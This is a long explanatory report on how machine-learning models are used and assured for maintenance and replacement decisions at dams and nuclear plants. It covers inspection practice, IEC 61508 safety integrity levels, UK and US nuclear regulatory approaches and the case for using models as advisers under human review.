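# Assuring machine-learning recommendations on maintenance and replacement in dams and nuclear plants

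## How maintenance decisions are made at dams and nuclear plants, and where models enter

Maintenance means inspecting equipment and structures, and repairing or replacing the parts that wear out. At a large dam or a nuclear power plant, a wrong maintenance decision can kill people as well as waste money. Many of these sites are old, and most of the world's concrete dams are near or past the end of their design life (Nogara and Bolzon, 2026, *AI contribution to the monitoring and safety assessment of dams*). Owners of dams and nuclear plants have begun to use machine-learning models to help decide what to inspect, repair, replace or leave alone. These models are programs that learn their behaviour from data, whereas ordinary programs follow rules that a person wrote.

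A recommendation model is a machine-learning model that produces advice on maintenance or replacement. Engineers call actions such as shutting down a reactor or opening a spillway gate safety functions, and they have decades of practice in showing that the equipment behind them will work when needed. They use standards that limit how often a safety function may fail, and safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for its use. A recommendation model does not perform safety functions, but a bad recommendation can leave a cracked part in service. People disagree about what an owner should have to show before relying on such a model. Some would use the models for advice now and base the safety claim on other protections. Others want machine-learning-specific evidence about the model itself. Still others would not rely at all on a model whose failures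 nobody can bound.

### A pump at a nuclear plant

As a bearing in a cooling-water pump starts to wear, the pump's vibration gradually rises. Sensors record the vibration, along with temperature and flow. If the plant uses a monitoring model, an alert goes to an analyst, who reviews it with operations and engineering staff before anyone works on the pump. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes this step in its September 2025 survey of AI uses, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, and adds that people need to verify the models' outputs.

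If staff confirm the alert, they write a condition report, which is an entry in the corrective action programme where a nuclear plant logs its problems and tracks its response. Plants record even minor problems. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum article as saying that plants document their response to anything "from a crack in the sidewalk to a fault in the reactor".

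An engineer then decides whether the pump can do its job until the next good chance to open it, and if so, whether it needs closer monitoring. Planners turn the decision into a work order, which covers the procedure, the spare parts, how to isolate the pump from the rest of the plant and how much radiation the crew can expect. Crews can strip some pumps while the reactor runs because there is a standby. Others have to wait for the refuelling outage, which comes every 18 to 24 months at most US plants.

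Many parts give no useful signal while the plant runs, so inspectors look for flaws during the outage using ultrasound, X-rays or other non-destructive tests, which leave the part intact. *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), in EPRI Journal, describes one such inspection. The journal is published by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body that works with the utilities. The steel lid of a pressurized water reactor has 60 to 80 small openings for the tubes that pass through it. A probe moves over the inside of each opening and records ultrasonic echoes, which an analyst then reviews. The recordings for one lid are equivalent to four miles of data, and a real sign of trouble may take up about a quarter of an inch, roughly one part in a million. Each opening takes about 90 minutes to review, so a lid takes 90 to 120 hours of concentrated work. Analysts work in shifts around the clock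 because the reactor earns no money during the review.

### A dam that leaks

All earth dams let some water through, but engineers worry when the flow changes. Suppose the flow at the foot of a dam has risen by a fifth in a month, while the reservoir level has hardly changed. The engineer first checks whether the instrument is working and whether it has rained, then goes to look at the water. Cloudy water is a bad sign because it can mean that the seepage is carrying away the dam's own soil.

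Nogara and Bolzon report that, besides flow, owners measure the dam's movement, temperature and strain, the opening of joints and cracks, and the water pressure inside and under the dam. Engineers compare each reading with the behaviour they expect and with thresholds they set in advance. A reading over a threshold leads to further investigation, more frequent monitoring or immediate action.

In addition to this routine, engineers carry out periodic safety reviews, in which they reassess the whole dam from its design records, inspections and measurements. *The role of AI technology in the management of dam safety* (Comerford, Salvaneschi and colleagues, 1992) reports that a number of countries require such assessments by law, generally because dams had failed. A review of the leaking dam might lead to a repair, such as injecting grout or building a filter that holds the soil in place. If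 the danger is more immediate, the owner can lower the reservoir. This reduces the pressure on the dam at once, but it sacrifices stored water and electricity, and lowering the water too fast can make the upstream slope of an earth dam slide.

Models mostly enter maintenance decisions by supplying the expected reading. A dam behaviour model predicts it from conditions such as the water level and the season, and engineers compare the prediction with the measurement. Nogara and Bolzon found that machine learning in this area usually comes before the diagnosis and does not replace it. They also found that the literature deals mostly with displacement and much less with seepage and water pressure. This is a problem because seepage and water pressure matter most for embankment dams, which are built of earth or rock.

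A dam is also usually unique, so its owner can't compare it with identical ones elsewhere, as the owner of a worn pump can compare it with the same model at many other plants. The owner has to rely mainly on the dam's own history, which includes no failure of the dam.

### Fixed intervals, condition and prediction

The oldest way to schedule maintenance is by the calendar, such as opening a pump every six years whatever its condition. In condition-based maintenance, operators wait until a measurement crosses a limit. In predictive maintenance, they estimate when the measurement will cross the limit and schedule the work before then.

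To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the pump vibrates at 3.0 millimetres per second, the limit is 4.5, and the vibration is rising by 0.2 a month. The pump will reach the limit in 1.5 ÷ 0.2, or seven and a half months, so if the next outage is ten months away, the plant should act before then. But if the data fit any rate of rise between 0.1 and 0.3, the time left is anywhere from 5 to 15 months. The engineer needs this range more than the single figure, because it shows that the pump could reach the limit either before or after the outage.

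The IAEA reports that some utilities are already moving from calendar-based to condition-based maintenance for various systems. Unnecessary maintenance costs money, exposes crews to radiation and can damage working equipment. In one IAEA example, a plant that continuously monitors the accuracy of its sensors can skip unnecessary calibrations, which saves labour and reduces radiation dose.

Fixed-interval maintenance can catch defects that a model misses. If a model misses a worn bearing in a pump, a crew will still find it when they open the pump as scheduled in year six. Under condition-based maintenance, the crew opens the pump only after an alarm, so no scheduled inspection would catch a false negative (a real defect or coming failure that the model does not flag). An owner who lengthens or drops the fixed intervals therefore relies more on the model, even though its error rate is unchanged.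 The IAEA lists longer gaps between inspections as a possible benefit of AI-aided inspection, and any owner who takes that benefit accepts a greater risk that a missed defect will go unnoticed.

Replacing a major component takes more planning than inspecting or repairing it, and is harder to reverse. In a pressurized water reactor, hot water from the core runs through thousands of thin tubes inside each steam generator. When inspectors find a tube with too deep a flaw, a crew plugs it, and the plant continues to operate with one fewer tube. Replacing the whole steam generator means ordering a very large component years ahead and planning a long outage, and nobody reinstalls the old one if the decision turns out to be wrong. Deferring the replacement costs little by comparison at first, but eventually becomes expensive.

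A large replacement also changes the maintenance that follows it. Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, decided more than 15 years ago to put new low-pressure turbines into three of its plants. One attraction, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Power & Operations*, was that the new turbines should run for several years without a major inspection. Replacements also give a model little data to learn from, because an owner makes few decisions of this size, and if it scraps a turbine early, nobody finds out how long the turbine would have lasted.

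### What the models produce

It helps to sort recommendation models by output, because the output determines what a mistake looks like.

Anomaly-detection models learn how a set of signals normally move together and raise an alarm when one departs from the rest. According to the analyst firm Verdantix, a model at Constellation's Limerick plant in Pennsylvania flagged miscalibrated sensors before they forced costly cuts in power. The firm's figure of $80 million saved over three years is a projection. Some models also replace a faulty sensor's reading with an estimate, as do the neural networks the IAEA describes for an Egyptian research reactor.

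Defect-detection models work on inspection data. EPRI's model for reactor lids screens the ultrasonic recordings first and marks regions for an analyst to review. In field trials it flagged about 3 percent of the data on average, which would cut the four miles of recordings to about 630 feet. Nearly all of the flagged length is still false alarms, because a quarter-inch indication would make up only about one part in 30,000 of it. EPRI deliberately tuned the model this way because an analyst can check a false alarm in a moment, while a missed crack could stay in the lid until the next inspection.

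Remaining-life forecasts estimate when a component will fail, as in the pump example. They are the hardest of these outputs to support. Developers working on image recognition can start from general-purpose networks that already work, but the IAEA lists remaining-life estimation among the problems with no generic solution, for which developers have to build the technical basis for each application.

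Priority rankings set the order in which staff handle work. According to the IAEA, several nuclear plants already use algorithms to rate the severity of condition reports and help decide what happens to each, which reduces evaluation time and makes labels more consistent. Every report stays in the system, but staff time is limited, so a ranking can still do harm by delaying reports near the bottom.

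Language-model assistants use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to search a plant's records and answer questions about them in text. Most of the publicity in 2026 has been about these assistants.

### Search assistants in the US fleet

In August 2026 the California company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, for US nuclear plants. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, nearly all 94 US reactors had a chance during the year to bring AI into their operations, and most did. That count includes AI tools other than NIVA. Nuclearn, a competitor that also sells tools for searching records and preparing paperwork, claims more than 65 US partners.

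*Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), presented at a Nuclear Regulatory Commission symposium in March, reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US industry's own safety body, sponsors NIVA and EPRI manages it. Atomic Canyon launched NIVA with two assistants, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). One answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, standards and technical reports. The other searches operating experience, meaning accounts of what went wrong at other plants and what people did about it, by meaning as well as by keyword. The retrieval engine was trained on more than 53 million pages of Nuclear Regulatory Commission documents. Plants, including Constellation's, tried the assistants for six months before the launch.

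The most widely offered AI in US nuclear plants searches documents rather than estimating the condition of equipment such as a pump. IEEE Spectrum stresses that NIVA and Nuclearn's models work under human supervision and are kept well away from plant operations. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects machines to stay out of operating decisions in the long term too, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026). The consultancy ScottMadden concludes that a search assistant should not need the same controls as an application that influences equipment reliability or an engineering decision.

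That seems right as a rule, but it can be hard to tell which side of it a given use falls on. "Operations" in these assurances means running the reactor, which is separate from maintenance planning, where the assistants are already in use. Southern Nuclear's in-house assistant helps staff prepare work packages and troubleshoot equipment, according to the American Nuclear Society's *AI at work*. Suppose an engineer evaluating the worn pump asks the assistant whether this bearing has failed early anywhere else, and the search misses the one report from a plant where it did. Although the assistant has estimated nothing about the pump, the engineer relies on incomplete evidence when approving it to run for another year.

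The plans for NIVA are moving in the same direction. Austin's slides list a third use, AI-assisted plans for "degraded components or system conditions", with the module due in the second quarter of 2026. In August it was still in development, with a pilot intended for later in the year. Atomic Canyon also sells Neutron, a platform that connects the same tools to a single plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. An assistant that uses a degraded component's history to draft a plan for it is a recommendation model.

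Models that assess equipment are at an earlier stage. The IAEA describes most proposed nuclear applications as still in the pilot phase, with the ranking of condition reports among the exceptions. Its survey leaves safety and security to a separate publication, so it describes what people are building without assessing how safe it is.

### How much authority a model has

The effect of a model's output depends on how it is used. In advisory use, a human considers the output along with other information and makes the decision. In supervisory use, the output determines the action unless a human intervenes. In autonomous use, the plant acts on the output without review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a finer scale, which the IAEA adopts. Level 0 involves no AI. At Levels 1 and 2, which correspond to advisory use, AI assists or augments human decisions. Level 3 corresponds to supervisory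 use, with machine decisions under human supervision, and Level 4 to autonomous use, with machine decisions and no human intervention.

The model's vibration alert on the pump is advisory. An analyst checks it and an engineer evaluates it, with no further input from the model.

The best example of supervisory use is the Ringhals plant in Sweden, where the utility Vattenfall used EPRI's lid-inspection model in two outages in 2025. The model screened all the data before any analyst saw it. A person then examined each region it flagged and made the decision, so the model's role there was advisory. Analysts also had access to the unflagged regions, but if nobody chooses to look at one, the model's output stands and that stretch of metal passes, so the same model can be supervisory for those regions.

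A model can also gain authority without any change to its software. In the first outage at Ringhals, the analysts distrusted the model and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and in the second outage the plant used it fully from the start. EPRI freezes the model once it has passed its qualification tests, so the same data will always give the same output. The analysts checked less because they had found no misses in a few days of review, even though real flaws are rare in this kind of inspection.

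In autonomous use, no human would review the inspection. EPRI Journal describes this as a future possibility that would require substantial further evidence and changes to the rules.

### China's smart dams, and a system from 1992

The most ambitious official aims are for dams. China's Ministry of Water Resources began twelve "smart dam" pilots in February 2025. The sites were deliberately varied and include finished dams and dams under construction, concrete and embankment dams, and mountain and plain locations, some at high altitude in severe cold. Officials and experts told the Xinhua reporter 魏弘毅 (2026, *科技赋能江河安澜*) in November that a smart dam should sense, diagnose, decide, execute and learn by itself. If "decide" and "execute" are meant literally, this is autonomous use.

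The results reported so far are more modest. The Tankeng hydropower station automated 122 satellite-positioning points that track the dam's movement. The Guxian project uses an AI system to assist expert review. The Dongzhuang project built a system to control temperature throughout the dam's construction, with the goal of a dam without joints. These are useful, but none is a model that decides on a repair. The ministry has not yet carried out the final acceptance of the pilots.

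Engineers at the Italian firm ISMES were already building an AI system to interpret dam instruments in 1992, when Comerford and colleagues described the prototype, DAMSAFE. It was an expert system, so its knowledge was written down by people rather than learned from data. Its core was a network of eighty processes that can occur in a dam and its surroundings, with the conditions under which one leads to another. The developers drew these from published accounts of dam failures and accidents and from talks with specialists. The program picked out peaks, trends and cycles in the instrument readings, matched them to processes in the network, traced the chain of events they suggested, and compared the result with descriptions of how the dam should and should not behave.

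DAMSAFE was meant to advise engineers, although its developers also had in mind a version that would generate warnings at the dam site. They wrote that the system "does not provide answers" but helps engineers to manage the problem. They also argued that a calculated probability of failure is a property of the mathematical model that produced it, not of the dam, because no list of failure scenarios is ever complete and nobody can test such a model against a real dam.

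## What assurance practice demands of a safety-critical control system

Comerford and colleagues argued that nobody can test a calculated failure probability against a real dam. Engineers do calculate such probabilities for the control systems at dams and reactors, and regulators accept them within limits. A control system is easier to specify than a dam because it has known inputs, few outputs and a function that can be stated in one sentence. All sides in the debate over recommendation models start from this practice, including people who think it cannot be extended to a trained model.

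### From a hazard to a target

Much of the practice comes from IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. Some industries use it directly, and others, including the nuclear industry, have standards derived from it. IEC 61508 organises the work as a safety lifecycle, in which each step supplies the requirements for the next.

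In an example with invented numbers, a pumped-storage power station pumps water up to a reservoir behind an embankment. Its ordinary controls stop the pumps when the reservoir is full.

The engineers begin with the hazard. If the ordinary controls fail to stop the pumps, water will run over the embankment and may wash it away. If the controls fail in this way once in five years, and the owner can tolerate an overflow no more than once in 10,000 years, something else has to stop the pumps nearly every time the controls fail.

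The engineers then define the safety function, which is to stop every pump within 30 seconds after the water reaches a stated level. The definition includes both the level and the time because without them nobody could say whether a test had passed.

*Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a guide from the control-equipment maker Omron, gives the formula for setting the target for a function that acts only when something goes wrong. The target average probability of failure on demand is h ÷ d, where h is the tolerable rate of the harmful event and d is the rate of demands on the function. Here h is 0.0001 a year and d is 0.2 a year, so the function may fail on 0.0005 of demands, or one in 2,000.

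IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The pump trip falls in SIL 3. The standard allows no claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands, however good the system. It has no SIL 0, and according to *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the British standards body BSI's page on the draft third edition, the draft does not cover a system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own with less integrity than SIL 1 requires.

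The SIL then determines how strictly the engineers must work. They turn the safety function into detailed requirements, divide those among hardware and software modules, and build and test each module. At every stage they verify that the result meets the requirements from the previous stage. Finally, they validate the whole system, in this case by simulating a full reservoir and checking that the pumps stop.

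People who did not build the system then assess it. The third edition of Part 1 of the standard, on which the IEC (2026) closed voting on 13 November, includes new requirements on how independent the assessors must be and on people's competence. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

IEC 61508 is less useful when protection depends on a person. BSI notes that a person can form part of a safety-related system, but that the standard does not cover human factors in detail. If the owner of the pumped-storage station relied on an operator to watch the level and stop the pumps, the standard would give little help in estimating how often the operator would fail to do so. An owner who uses a recommendation model as an adviser has the same problem, because protection then depends on an engineer noticing a bad recommendation.

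### Worn parts and wrong designs

IEC 61508 divides failures into two kinds that engineers handle very differently: random hardware failures, which happen when parts wear out or break, and systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the specification, design, installation or software.

Engineers can calculate the effect of random failures from failure rates. Suppose the level sensor fails silently at a rate λ of one failure per million hours, and a technician tests it every τ hours. The probability that it has failed is close to zero just after a test and rises to about λτ just before the next, so the average is about λτ ÷ 2. This average is 0.0044 with yearly tests (every 8,760 hours), which is in the SIL 2 band, and about 0.0004 with monthly tests, in the SIL 3 band. Doubling the test interval doubles the average probability that the sensor has failed, even if the equipment is unchanged.

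A second sensor also helps against random failure, provided that one cause does not disable both. Neither measure helps much against a systematic error. In December 2005 the upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk pumped-storage plant in Missouri overflowed and its embankment gave way. The instruments that measured the water level had come loose and read too low, so the pumps kept running. Separate backup probes sat higher than the lowest point of the reservoir wall, so the water went over the wall before it reached them. Because the probes were in the wrong place rather than worn out, a spare set at the same height would not have helped.

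IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic. If a program fails on a certain input, it will fail on that input every time, and so will every copy of it. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics still have a place in judging software, contrary to what some engineers conclude, because the inputs a program receives can depend on chance. A program that always fails on one input in 10,000 has a meaningful probability of failure if we know how often each input occurs in use.

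According to the same work, IEC 61508's average probability of failure on demand is poorly suited to software. The standard defines it as unavailability, the share of time in which the system cannot perform its function. A program that is always running has an unavailability of zero, even if its answers are sometimes wrong. For software, and even more for a trained model, the useful figure is the chance of a wrong answer on demand.

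Nobody can look up the rate at which programmers make mistakes and calculate a SIL from it, so the standard requires more rigorous design, review and testing for higher SILs. It is reasonable to expect rigorous methods to leave fewer errors, but it is a judgement to conclude from their use that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

### How the nuclear industry adapts this

Nuclear engineers start by sorting functions by importance. IEC 61226 (IEC, 2020) sets out how to categorise each function and then classify the systems that perform it. Category A functions, such as shutting down the reactor, have the main role in preventing a serious accident. Category B and C functions contribute less. A system's class determines which design rules apply to it.

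IEC 61513 sets requirements for whole systems and is, in effect, the nuclear version of IEC 61508. IEC 60880 covers software for category A functions, and IEC 62138 covers software for categories B and C. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), links these categories to SILs and to the failure probability an operator may claim.

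| Function and system | Software standard | IEC 61508 methods expected at first | Initial claim | Best claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A, class 1 | IEC 60880 | SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Category B, class 2 | IEC 62138 | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Category C, class 3 | IEC 62138 | SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

The limit of one failure in 10,000 demands applies to any single computer-based safety system. IEC 61508 permits claims up to ten times stronger, but ONR bases its limit on what current techniques can justify. An operator who offers no robust justification can claim no better than about three failures in ten demands, which is hardly any protection.

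ONR also warns its inspectors about operators who combine many weak systems to support a strong claim. Suppose a plant uses a vibration model, a trending program and a search assistant, and claims that each would miss a problem one time in ten. Multiplying these rates gives a one in 1,000 chance that all three miss it, but only if they fail independently, and software faults that could make them fail together are hard to find. ONR wants the combined claim for such systems in one accident sequence to be no better than about one in ten.

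For the most important functions, safety systems have to be independent in their technology too. Where category A functions need more than one kind of safety system and one of them uses computers, ONR expects another to work without computers.

US plants instead use IEEE 603, which sets the criteria for safety systems and is built on the single-failure criterion, under which no single failure may prevent the safety function. IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for digital computers. US engineers argue from design rules such as redundancy and separation and do not have to reach a SIL, because IEEE 603 is not a functional-safety standard in the IEC sense.

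### Good production and independent checking

British practice bases the case for safety software on what ONR calls production excellence and independent confidence building. EDF Energy (2012) used both in its safety report for a new reactor design.

The operator shows production excellence by demonstrating that the supplier built the system well, from the first specification to the final test on site. For a class 1 system, the verifiers should belong to a different department from the designers. Tests should run every line of the code at least once and, for class 1, every path through it. The program should run its steps in a fixed order, and a separate hardware timer should detect if it hangs. ONR gives 12 months as an example of how long a complete class 1 reactor safety system might run under test on site before active commissioning.

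In independent confidence building, a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with different methods. The team analyses the code without running it and audits the supplier's tests. For class 1 systems, the machine code is also translated back into a form that can be compared with the specification, to catch errors introduced by the compiler or anything else. ONR also highly recommends statistical testing, in which testers feed the system inputs in the proportions it will meet in service. Showing with 99 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 tests without a failure.

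If the independent team finds many faults, the operator has to fix them, go back through the production process to look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. Strength in either the production process or the independent checks can partly compensate for weakness in the other, but both must be sound.

ONR requires engineers to analyse how a modification affects each safety function, test it on equipment identical to the installed system, and load the approved program only as a whole. It does not let operators adjust safety software on the running plant to get round a maintenance problem.

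### A small safety case

A safety case brings this work together in an argument that others can check. Many British nuclear safety cases use a structure of claims, arguments and evidence. The claim is what the operator wants people to accept, the evidence is what it can show them, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on workshops where regulators and nuclear companies drafted mock cases for AI systems around three claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them initially, and that it will go on meeting them. These claims suit conventional systems just as well. Take a function that shuts down, or trips, the reactor when the coolant pressure gets too high. The top claim might be that the system will drop the control rods within two seconds of the pressure reaching its limit, and will fail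 to do so on no more than one demand in 10,000. Below it would come something like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are sufficiently defined | Engineers have identified the faults that can raise the pressure, and the limit leaves time to act in the fastest of them | Fault list, pressure calculations, independent review of the specification |
| The system meets them initially | Hardware failures are rare enough, and independent checks found no serious design errors | Reliability calculation, tests matched to each requirement, code analysis, statistical tests |
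| The system will go on meeting them | Regular tests reveal hidden failures, and nobody can change the system without a new assessment | Test results, modification records, log of faults in service |

An assessor would examine the arguments most closely. For example, correct pressure calculations would not support the claim if the fault list omitted a valve closure that could happen faster than any fault on the list.

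In Britain the operator also has to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Even after meeting the numerical target, the operator must take any further measure that would reduce the risk, unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If another pressure sensor would cost £60,000 and remove a risk valued at £50,000, the operator should probably fit it, because the cost is only slightly higher than the benefit. If the sensor would cost £5 million, the operator could refuse. The courts have set no ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so the cases in between require judgement.

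ONR expects the operator to compare the risks and benefits of a system that uses AI with those of the alternatives over the system's whole life, although there is often little real-world data for this. Under this comparison, an operator could have to explain why it does not use a cheap model that would clearly find cracks inspectors miss.

### How engineers judge a dam

Engineers can treat a dam's gates and their controls much like a reactor trip. A spillway gate has to open in a flood, and engineers can specify how far and how fast, then test it. They can't treat the dam itself this way, because an embankment does not operate on demand, nobody can test it to failure, and its most important parts may be soil that a contractor placed 80 years ago. No standard assigns it a safety integrity level (SIL), so its safety depends on repeated review by qualified engineers.

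In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most hydropower dams that the federal government does not own. Under Part 12D of its rules, independent consultants inspect the larger and more hazardous of these dams every five years. Every second inspection is a comprehensive assessment of the whole dam and its records.

This assessment centers on a potential failure modes analysis, in which engineers who know the dam meet to work out, step by step, how it could fail. In an embankment dam, for example, a leak might start in the core, the filter does not hold the soil back, the leak widens, and nobody notices in time to lower the reservoir. The engineers then estimate how likely each step is, given the ones before it. If their estimates for a year are 0.01, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the chance of the dam failing this way in that year is their product, 0.00002, or one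 in 50,000.

The Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers, two federal agencies that own many dams, compare such estimates with risk guidelines. Reclamation considers action increasingly justified when the estimated chance of failure exceeds one in 10,000 a year or the expected loss of life exceeds 0.001 deaths a year. The dam in the example is well below the guideline for chance of failure. But if its failure would kill 100 people, the expected loss is 0.002 deaths a year, twice the guideline. These figures are guides to a decision, not pass-or-fail limits. The Corps also asks whether the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

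The method shows where a recommendation model would enter the safety argument for a dam. The last step in the sequence is that nobody notices the leak in time. If engineers came to rely on a model that missed such leaks, and the probability of this step rose from 0.2 to 0.4, then even with no change in the dam itself, the probability of failure would double to one in 25,000.

It also relies much more on judgement than the calculation for a sensor does. Experienced people arrive at the 0.2 by discussing the dam, and another group might arrive at 0.1 or 0.5. The number provides part of the protection and the discussion provides the rest, because someone may mention a wet patch that was never recorded. Except for the gates and controls, a dam owner who wants to use a model therefore has no equivalent of IEC 61513 to assess it against, and has to persuade the engineers who carry out the review.

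### Where a trained model does not fit

The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) looked at these standards together in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They noted that the standards were not written with AI in mind, and suggested that operators start with them and look for gaps.

The difficulties below apply mainly to large models such as neural networks. A simple dam behaviour model may be a formula with only five or six coefficients, which an engineer can check like any other calculation. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 makes a similar distinction by sorting software technologies into classes, one of which it covers only together with a separate AI specification.

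Assurance practice demands a complete specification, such as a statement of what the pump trip should do at every water level. Developers cannot write one for a model that finds cracks in ultrasonic recordings, because nobody can describe what every crack looks like, which is why they train the model on examples. They can still specify how well the model should perform overall. In one of ONR's workshop cases, a model that examines X-ray images of welds has a target of finding 90 percent of the serious defects, with 95 percent confidence. An assessor can tell from this target how many defects the model may miss, but not which ones. ONR points out that when requirements are incomplete, a risk assessment has no clear reference point, and it becomes hard even to identify what counts as a failure.

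**Traceability from requirement to code.** In conventional software, an assessor can trace a requirement to the module that implements it and the test that checks it. A neural network's learned behaviour is spread over thousands or millions of numerical weights, and no group of them corresponds to a requirement such as "flag cracks near the weld". The usual measures of test coverage also become uninformative, because a network typically runs the same arithmetic on every image. A single image can therefore exercise nearly every line of the code and reveal almost nothing about how the model will handle the next one.

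Assurance practice demands failure modes that engineers can analyse. A sensor can read high, read low or stick, and engineers can work out the consequences of each. A machine-learning model can fail on an image that looks ordinary to a person, and engineers may never learn why. The three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone could not give significant assurance for most AI systems. Research that ONR commissioned and published in April 2026 found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences, but also that operators could use AI successfully in many applications alongside conventional technology.

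Assurance practice requires a safety-critical control system's behaviour to stay fixed between changes. A frozen model, such as EPRI's model for reactor lids, meets this condition in a narrow sense. But the evidence for it comes from a particular set of data, and a new probe or an ageing component can produce different data. Conventional software also depends on its surroundings, but its specification defines the range of inputs it can handle, and a simple check can reject anything outside that range. A model's range is much harder to define. ONR therefore counts unintended shifts in the data, as well as planned upgrades, among the changes that can invalidate earlier assurance, and asks operators to decide in advance which changes require a new validation.

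## The first position: use models now as advisers and rest the safety claim on other protections

Even if nobody can fully specify a trained model or measure how often it fails, an owner can still use it as long as safety does not depend on it. The model gives advice, and the safety claim rests on fixed inspection intervals, conventional alarms and engineering reviews. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) argues that the safety claim can rest on conventional systems where they work in parallel with an AI system. Several nuclear regulators and many operators tend to favour this position.

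The approach suits maintenance better than the control room. A maintenance engineer often has days to judge an AI system's advice, while an operator may have seconds, and Bye expects human oversight to be easier when there is more time. But Bye also warns that maintenance can leave latent failures. If a crew reassembles a backup valve wrongly, nobody may notice until the plant needs the valve.

### What an owner stands to gain

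The first benefit is earlier detection. A crew may open a pump once in six years, but a model can monitor its vibration continuously, and CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect AI to process far more data than conventional methods can. Another is a lower radiation dose for inspectors, who would enter radioactive areas less often. Owners could also move inspectors from parts that are almost certainly sound to parts that are more likely to fail.

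Figures for these benefits are scarce. AMS, a US company that sells instrument monitoring to nuclear plants, estimates that its method saves a typical large pressurized water reactor about 100 calibrations per fuel cycle. The estimate does not cover radiation doses avoided or accidents prevented.

The case for using models now also depends on how imperfect present practice is. If inspectors find nine out of ten cracks, an owner who doesn't use a model still misses the tenth. If a model adds inspections and cancels none, the extra inspections might find some of the missed cracks. The model doesn't need to be very reliable to be useful, because the existing inspections continue whether it is right or wrong.

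US companies mostly describe their plans in these terms. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* puts human-in-the-loop design first among the traits of applications that already deliver value. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* reports that at this Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) workshop, the reactor developer X-energy presented models that forecast equipment health, and the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked for flexible rules.

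### Four regions on a chart

In their joint paper of September 2024, the Canadian, British and US regulators sorted AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the systems have.

| | A human decides, with help from AI | AI decides, with or without human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: for example, aids to designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4: for example, AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |
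| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: potentially the most freedom to deploy | Region 2: more need to keep the model maintained and under change control |

Advice on maintaining safety systems therefore belongs in region 3. In this region, people can check the output before anyone acts on it, but an unnoticed error could seriously affect safety, so the regulators call for a robust verification process. They also warn about common-cause failure, in which one flaw affects several reactors that use the same system.

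Advice on other equipment would usually fall in region 1, although the regulators' example of a turbine-maintenance model shows that such advice can still affect reactor safety indirectly. The regulators offer the chart as a way to think about risk and do not claim that it measures risk.

A model that recommends leaving equipment alone is harder to place. A crew can check a recommendation to open a pump by opening it. Opening the pump is also the surest way to check a recommendation to wait, but that is the work the advice was meant to save. An engineer can look at the vibration record instead, but the model may have used the same record. When nobody makes an independent check, the use looks more like region 4, as with metal that the lid-inspection model at Ringhals does not flag and nobody reviews.

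For region 4, the regulators say that either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the harm when it doesn't. One suggestion is to bound the model by using conventional systems to restrict its inputs and outputs. If every permitted output is safe, people can rely on the surrounding design instead of the model. The regulators also recommend keeping the surrounding systems as simple as possible, because engineers can analyse how simple equipment fails.

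### Whether US rules leave room for this

In June 2023 the NRC began reviewing whether its existing rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a contractor, examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. The NRC published the result in October 2024 and summarises it as finding the framework "generally sufficient", though more guidance might help in some areas. The agency's senior data scientist, Matt Dennis, also called the regulations fairly flexible, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

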